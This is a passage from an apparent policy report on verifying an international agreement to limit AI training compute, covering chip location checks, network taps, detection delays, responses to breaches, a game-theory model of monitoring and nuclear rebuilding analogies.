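Chips can also help to prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key, and the time taken limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Two estimates of the cost differ, but both are tiny compared with the price of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for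 the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same original study for a much lower figure, under $1 million in total over several years.

The check works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it gives no information about racks in storage. It is also imprecise. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a more precise version that uses a radio inside the chip package, but even in simulation its round-trip times varied by 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to about 260 kilometres of fibre. That version could help show that a rack stored abroad had returned to the country, but it could not reliably distinguish the campus from a warehouse a day's drive away.

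### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the site's cost, and taps on the optical links inside it about 0.2 to 1.5%. For an assumed $20 billion site, that is under $2 million for the outside connections and $40–300 million for the links inside. Much of the hardware is already on sale, but questions remain about signal strength, security and how fast manufacturers could produce it. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on model serving alone.

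A tap captures traffic at its own level of the network and traffic passing to higher levels, but not traffic that stays below it. A partitioned campus is therefore relatively easy to monitor, because only a few connections remain between its parts. If the parts were used to train one model together, they would have to exchange updates over those connections. A jump in traffic volume could raise an alarm within minutes, provided inspectors knew what normal traffic looked like.

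Working out what the campus is computing takes longer. In Cankaya's design, the taps record a time-stamped fingerprint of each message while the owner keeps the originals. Inspectors later ask for a random sample of the originals and check that they match both the fingerprints and the work the owner declared. The delay depends on how often inspectors run these checks.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that fingerprints all traffic entering and leaving a site, which is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving unnoticed. The device does not directly detect the work, so it might not provide evidence of a forbidden run until the finished model is leaving the site. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

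The delays below come from tests or simulations for the power rhythm and the chip probes. The others are judgements.

| Means | What it can register | Readiness in late 2026 | Delay from event to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary satellite images | Trenches, lorries, new buildings | In routine use | Days to weeks |
| Thermal satellite images | Heat from a refilled site | One commercial satellite | Days to weeks |
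| Site meter, total power | A refill | In routine use | Minutes to 4 days |
| Site meter, power rhythm | Training where none is allowed | Simulated | 5 minutes to a day, sometimes longer |
| Current probes on chips | Work unlike what the owner declared | Tested on one chip | Seconds |
| Electronic seals, live cameras | Opened stores, work on cables | In nuclear use | Minutes to a day |
| Inspectors' counts | Missing or added racks | In use for exports | Up to the time between visits |
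| Location checks | Rough location of running chips | Prototype | Minutes after the next request |
| Network taps | Traffic between parts or leaving the site | Components on sale | Minutes for volume, days or weeks for audits |

### Open and concealed breaches

These delays matter only if the owner tries to hide the reversal. If a government expels the inspectors or disconnects their equipment, other governments know within hours. They may even know in advance, as in 2002, when North Korea announced the end of its nuclear freeze nine days before it began to cut the seals.

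*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Governments could then respond without first proving what was happening inside the campus. But they would have lost their meters and cameras, so they would know that a breakout had probably begun without knowing how far it had progressed.

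Detecting a concealed breach would depend heavily on human sources. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work the closest to ready, and expect chip features, taps and sensors to need considerable further research. Scher and Thiergart think human intelligence could be in place within a year. It should work best against physical reversals, because recabling takes hundreds of technicians, while a few dozen engineers might be enough to switch a converted campus to training. Nobody can say how soon one of these workers would talk, so the estimates below do not rely on human sources.

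### From an alarm to an accepted finding

When a monitor raises an alarm, other governments still can't be sure there has been a breach, because a mismatch in the data could come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the analysis. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls this the attribution problem. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if governments treat every mismatch as a violation, but an owner has little to fear from being noticed if governments accept every excuse.

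Cankaya suggests testing the equipment beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like. The parties would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending with a decision on whether the cause was error or intent. The draft leaves the details of that procedure open.

Physical evidence should be the quickest to confirm. An inspector on site can see and photograph reconnected cables or refilled racks within a day. A suspicious pattern of power use is harder to confirm, because inspectors must find out what software was running, and the owner can object that this would expose trade secrets. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve disputes over access to undeclared sites. The same limit here would exceed the 15 to 23 days in which a converted campus could restart and finish the smaller run.

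The table gives estimated times from the first step of a concealed reversal. The time to an accepted finding is the detection time used in the definition of breakout. The last column applies to governments that have only satellite images.

| Reversal | First alarm | Accepted finding | With satellite images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathered, monitored use | 1–30 days | 3–45 days | Perhaps never |
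| Converted to serving | 5 minutes–10 days | 2–34 days | Perhaps never |
| Partition, ports switched off | Minutes–1 day | 1–14 days | Perhaps never |
| Partition, cables or switches removed | Hours–2 days | 1–5 days | Perhaps never |
| Downsized, racks switched off in place | Minutes–1 day | 1–3 days | 3–21 days |
| Downsized, racks in sealed storage | Minutes–4 days | 1–7 days | 1–5 weeks |
| Downsized, racks destroyed | 1–94 days | 3–101 days | 3–5 months |

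The alarm time for conversion is the only figure based partly on published tests, which were simulations. Its upper end allows for up to ten days of preparation before training begins. The alarm times for downsizing are based partly on calculations of rising power and partly on judgement. All the other figures, including every time to an accepted finding, are judgements. The table omits an unconditional exemption because it would provide no monitors.

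The range for destroyed racks is wide because the first step is an order for new chips. If suppliers have to report their sales, governments can learn of the order within days. Otherwise, the first sign may be the rise in power use after the chips arrive, about three months later.

A longer breakout time can be worse for other governments if nobody sees an early step. Suppose the owner of a downsized campus leaves 5,400 racks in place, switched off but with their power supply intact. The larger run ends by day 137. If governments accept on day 3 that a breach has begun, they have 134 days of warning.

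Suppose the agreement had also removed the transformers for those racks, and replacements take two years. The owner orders them on day 0 and starts the run on the 600 racks that still have power, without exceeding the cap. The larger run now ends on day 791. If nobody notices the order, the first alarm comes when power rises on day 730, and governments accept the finding on day 733. They have 58 days of warning, less than half as much as before, although breakout takes almost six times as long. If the transformer supplier had to report the order, and governments accepted the finding on day 30, they would have 761 days of warning.

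## How much warning is enough?

Whether 58 days of warning is enough depends on what other governments can do in that time. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Most debate about disarmament then concerned how to detect violations, but he asked what would follow detection. Iklé had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a country only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

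*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes four possible consequences of a detected violation that Iklé considered: a reaction from world opinion, political measures by the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would exist without an agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would deter cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country would struggle to maintain them because it would not want to endanger its other long-term policies.

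Merely restoring the earlier situation is also a weak deterrent. A violator that is caught ends up about where it would have been without an agreement, and one that isn't caught comes out ahead. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted the injured country to go further and build up its forces, even though this would raise military spending and might start an arms race.

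### Four responses and the time they take

Governments that discovered a forbidden training run could talk to the violator, impose sanctions, resume their own training or use force. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Response | Time to decide | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Days to weeks | Weeks to months, if they work at all |
| Sanctions | Weeks to years | Months to years |
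| Resuming one's own training | Weeks | 1 day to 11 months to restore a campus, then the run itself |
| Force | Days to years | Hours to days |

Talks are the easiest response, but the owner can keep training during them, so they gain time only if the owner stops the training run first.

Countries can take years to agree on sanctions. Britain, France and Germany waited six years after Iran's first breach of the 2015 deal before they triggered the return of UN sanctions, though the procedure itself took only 30 days. Sanctions can work, at least in combination with talks. Roberts notes that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping to move North Korea's leaders in the crisis of the 1990s. Against an AI breakout, a ban on chip sales would be effective if the owner had to replace destroyed accelerators, but would do little if the accelerators were intact.

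A government could end a run within hours by destroying the campus or its power supply, but deciding to do so could take much longer. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites only after a long delay. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would risk war between nuclear powers, so governments would probably try everything else first.

Governments may also avoid making any decision. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) cites the weapons inspector David Kay, who found that officials sometimes overlook violations because acknowledging them would force an unpleasant choice. Kay's examples include Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars.

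Even a government that wants to act may struggle to convince others. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, and Roberts says its failure to prove this led many friendly governments to distrust American evidence. He adds that countries rarely help to punish cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's breach of it.

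A government that had already decided how to respond might need only weeks of warning, while one that first had to form a coalition to impose sanctions might need more than the year that negotiators sought in the Iran deal.

### The time before a rival catches up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, dated November 2026, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan calculates how quickly a country would have to respond if it did so by resuming its own AI development. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause, so the gap between them stays fixed. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower reaches the point where the leader paused.

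At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind the leader and would take 12 months to catch up. It initially gets about 81% of its progress from copying the leader's methods, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, less remains to copy, and the follower depends more on its own, slower research. The lag and catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan fitted the rates of copying and research to them.

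Let T be the catch-up time, D the time until the leader finds the breach and ℓ the delay before its response takes effect. The leader stays ahead if:

D + ℓ < T

The leader must therefore find the breach within T − ℓ, which Gan calls the response window. If the pause is due to end before this window closes, the leader restarts on schedule. The condition is the same as requiring warning time to exceed response time, with catch-up time in place of breakout time. But catch-up time covers a country's whole research effort rather than the single training run that breakout time covers.

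The window shrinks even while both countries comply. Gan assumes that each doubles its computing capacity for permitted work every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. Catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year of compliance and to 5.74 after two. A leader that needed ten months to discover a breach would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

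Catch-up time falls much more slowly than computing capacity grows. Capacity grows 16-fold in two years, but research speed in the model rises only with the square root of capacity, so research becomes four times as fast. More chips also don't help the follower copy.

Capping the size of each site would not stop this growth, so the agreement would also have to limit chip production or the country's total capacity.

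### How much monitoring deters a breach

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breach. Each country values four outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other never responds | B | 3.2 |
| Both comply | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | S | 0.6 |

With these values, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

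Suppose monitoring would uncover a breach at an average rate of m findings per month. If w is the response window in months, the chance that a breach escapes notice for the whole window is e^(−mw). A country that escapes notice gets B. If the other country finds the breach in time, it restarts and both get R. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as:

C ≥ e^(−mw) × B + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Solving this for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

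m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)]

Here ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. If the window halves, the rate of findings has to double.

Monitoring also costs each country η for every unit of m, and a country will join only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as a race after it has paid. That sets an upper limit:

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

An agreement is possible only if both countries will accept enough monitoring to deter violations. In the example, ξ is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383, and η is 27. The upper limit on monitoring is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings per month, and the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

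| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The table assumes the leader can respond immediately, so the window equals catch-up time. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breach, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

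Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost rather than measuring them, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. It lasts until month 25.5 if the countries also agree to do the same amount of safety research and verify it, because cooperation is then safer and worth more.

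The monitoring in this example is very weak. At the start of the pause, the average time to a finding is about 31 months, and the leader has only a 32% chance of discovering a breach before the follower catches up. That is just enough to deter a follower that weighs the odds exactly as assumed in the model, because it would lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if it succeeded. If it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take 0.192 findings per month, about 3.5 times the rate the countries would pay for.

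Seals and meters at a declared campus could produce an accepted finding within days or weeks. Gan's detection rate is more plausible for a secret project at an undeclared site.

The model also supports Iklé's argument for punishment. When the leader restarts, a violator gets R, the same as if there had been no agreement. If discovery also brought a penalty P, the temptation to cheat would be ln[(B − R + P) ÷ (C − R + P)]. With P at 0.5, the temptation falls from 0.383 to 0.300, and the shortest workable window falls from 6.89 months to 5.40. Cooperation would still be possible after two years. This extension is not among Gan's results, and it assumes that the country imposing the penalty loses nothing by doing so, whereas Iklé expected it to lose a lot.

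### Rivals that are closer, and threats they may not carry out

The agreement is harder to sustain if the countries are more alike. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind but with as much computing as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. That is less than the 6.89 months needed for an agreement, so none is possible unless monitoring is cheaper.

If the countries are equal in capability too, whichever one cheats immediately takes the lead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a cheating country needed the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to win, cooperation would last until month 12.4.

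Governments disagree about how far apart the leading countries are, and the gap may change. Finke assumes American models will stay around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to the lag in Gan's main example. But the American lead in computing is large, so the example with equal computing describes a future in which China has caught up in computing.

It is also unclear whether catching up with a frozen leader would be decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, which waits out the full 36 months. The leader then restarts and still reaches the final capability level first, at month 39.6. The response window therefore matters only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead, for example by using its models to weaken the other country.

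A threat to restart deters only if the other side believes it. In the main example, racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the leader would restart. Using the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% for a race from the start of the pause and 2.3% for three years of cooperation. The leader would rather let the follower advance than join that race, and the follower would know it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to become credible. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

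The governments most worried about AI would be the most eager to sign an agreement but the least likely to restart if another party broke it. If the agreement relied on restarting as its main response to a breach, these governments would need another response, such as sanctions or force.

### Slow reversal also slows the response

Measures that make a campus slow to restore give other governments more time to respond to a breach, but they also slow those governments in restoring their own campuses. A country that has put most of its accelerators in a warehouse cannot respond to a breach by starting a training run the following week. In Gan's formula, each month of delay shortens the response window by a month. The table shows the month in which cooperation ends.

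| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Cannot start | Cannot start | Cannot start |

At the example's monitoring cost, a delay of more than 5.1 months would rule out the agreement from the beginning, because the window starts at 12 months and has to be at least 6.89 months. Refilling the reference campus from a sealed warehouse takes between 73 and 325 days. Cooperation would last until about month nine with the fastest refill, but could not start with the slowest.

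Those figures overstate the problem when the violator also has to restore a campus. Suppose two countries each have a reference campus and 5,400 racks stored in a sealed warehouse. The first breaks its seals on day 0, refills at the faster rate and finishes the larger run on day 170. The second accepts on day 7 that a breach has begun, takes 30 days to decide on its response, and then refills and trains at the same pace. It finishes on day 207, and the gap is only 37 days because both countries need the same time to refill.

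If both campuses had instead been serving old models, the second country might have needed 34 days to accept the finding. It would then have finished 64 days behind the first, although both campuses could have returned to training within days. In a race between equally prepared countries, the gap depends only on detection and decision times.

But the countries may not be equally prepared, because a violator can hire and train installation crews in advance. If the second country could install only 17 racks a day while the first installed 82, it would finish on day 318, 148 days after the first.

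A secret project avoids the delay. Suppose 60,000 undeclared accelerators start the smaller run on day 0 and finish on day 96. Another government accepts the finding on day 60 and decides on day 90 to respond. If its reference campus is intact and ready to train, it can finish a run of the same size on about day 103, a week behind. If its racks are in a warehouse, it finishes between day 133 and day 163, five to ten weeks behind.

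Slow reversal is most useful against breaches at declared campuses and most harmful when the violator has hidden chips. It also makes sanctions and force more attractive responses, because neither requires the responding country to restore its own campus.

Governments could shorten the delay by letting an injured party start refilling its campus at the first alarm, provided it did not train until the other parties accepted the finding. But a false alarm could then set off preparations on both sides, a risk similar to one nuclear strategists have argued about for decades.

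### Can the ability to rebuild deter cheating?

If every country gave up its nuclear weapons, many would still know how to make them. Some strategists have proposed using that ability as a deterrent, under names such as "weaponless deterrence" and "virtual nuclear arsenals". Ford, a former American arms-control official, traces the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946. The report proposed that an international authority run all dangerous nuclear plants and spread them among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize the ones on theirs.

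The writer Jonathan Schell developed the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that any country that rebuilt its arsenal would soon face others that had done the same, so "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". A letter to *The New York Review of Books* defended him on the ground that nuclear weapons could deter even if none existed, because people would still know how to make them.

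Later proposals were more specific about speed. In 1993 researchers at the RAND Corporation imagined that major powers would keep a few weapons and be able to rebuild hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months. In 1997 the political scientist Michael Mazarr proposed that the major powers partly dismantle their weapons but stay able to reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks.

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that such a world could be more dangerous than one with some weapons left. He thought it made more sense to ask how many weapons a country could produce, and how soon, than whether it has the bomb. In a crisis, each government would expect the others to start rebuilding and would rush to do so itself. The first to finish could attack its rivals' factories or threaten to. Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rebuilding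 at a moment's notice.

The critics also expected countries to compete over readiness in peacetime. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, thought governments would worry constantly that others could rebuild faster. Ford points out in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* that a country that expects to rebuild more slowly has reason to start sooner in a crisis. This strengthens the objection to slow reversal, since a government that doubted its installation crews might break the seals on suspicion alone.

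Mazarr replied that countries were very unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford finds no basis for this confidence, because the winner of a race to rearm could have strong reasons to strike before its rival was ready. Schell and others accepted that the ability to rebuild must survive an attack. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought deep tunnels could protect it. Ford doubts this would be easy, since a country would have to protect its factories, materials, delivery systems and communications together.

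The argument depends on conditions that nobody has tested. *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2016) examines when countries would have little incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary might do so.

AI campuses do poorly on one of Schell's conditions. A gigawatt campus needs large power lines and cooling equipment in the open, so a rival could disable it with conventional weapons. This gives the side losing the race a reason to attack, even before either side has finished a model. Spreading accelerators over many sites would make such an attack harder, but would also make them harder to count.

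The first country to finish a training run may gain less than the first to build a bomb. A bomb can destroy a rival's factory at once, but a new model may take months to produce a military or economic advantage, and the second country could finish its own model in the meantime. If most governments believed this, equal readiness to restart could deter cheating reasonably well, because a violator could expect a lead of only a few weeks. But if they believed even that lead would be decisive, the same readiness would lead them to restart at the first sign of trouble.

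Rules for restarting could reduce the pressure. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings (2012) argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for how major powers could rearm after a violation. Schelling suggested that rivals might quickly negotiate a "rearmament agreement", under which each built a small deterrent while inspections continued. An AI agreement could similarly let both sides refill their campuses at the same fixed rate while inspectors counted the racks, so that neither had to guess how far the other had got. But this would help only if the violator preferred an open, equal race to the secret one it had already started.

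### Notice before leaving

A country may also want to leave an agreement lawfully. Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal and allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances. The agreement he has in mind would limit the computing used for training, and its members would be China and the NATO countries. No member would be able to shut down another's data centres.

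The notice period matches the fastest data-centre build so far, so that members could train again before a rival outside the agreement had a site ready for newly acquired chips. The period would need to be shorter if builders became faster. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent such a build-up. With good monitoring of chips outside the agreement, they would detect it early and could accept a longer period.

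Four months is fairly short by past standards. According to Finke, it falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements, so roughly seven in ten were longer.

He set the period to protect a member that wants to leave, but it would also give those that stay some warning. If the owner of a grandfathered campus gave four months' notice and then started the smaller run, other governments would have about 133 days, instead of 13, before the run finished. They could spend the notice period restoring their own campuses, which would remove much of the delay in their response.

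The agreement would have to specify what the departing country may do during the notice period. If it could bring racks back from a warehouse, it would finish a 73-day refill before the four months were over. The smaller run would then end on about day 133 as well, and storing the racks would have given the other governments no extra time. If the country had to leave the seals in place until the notice expired, the run would end on day 163 at the earliest.

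Members may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing country to give three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Finke notes that the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea had cut the seals at Yongbyon before the announcement. A government in such a hurry will not wait out a four-month notice period, so planners should not count that period as warning against a deliberate breach.
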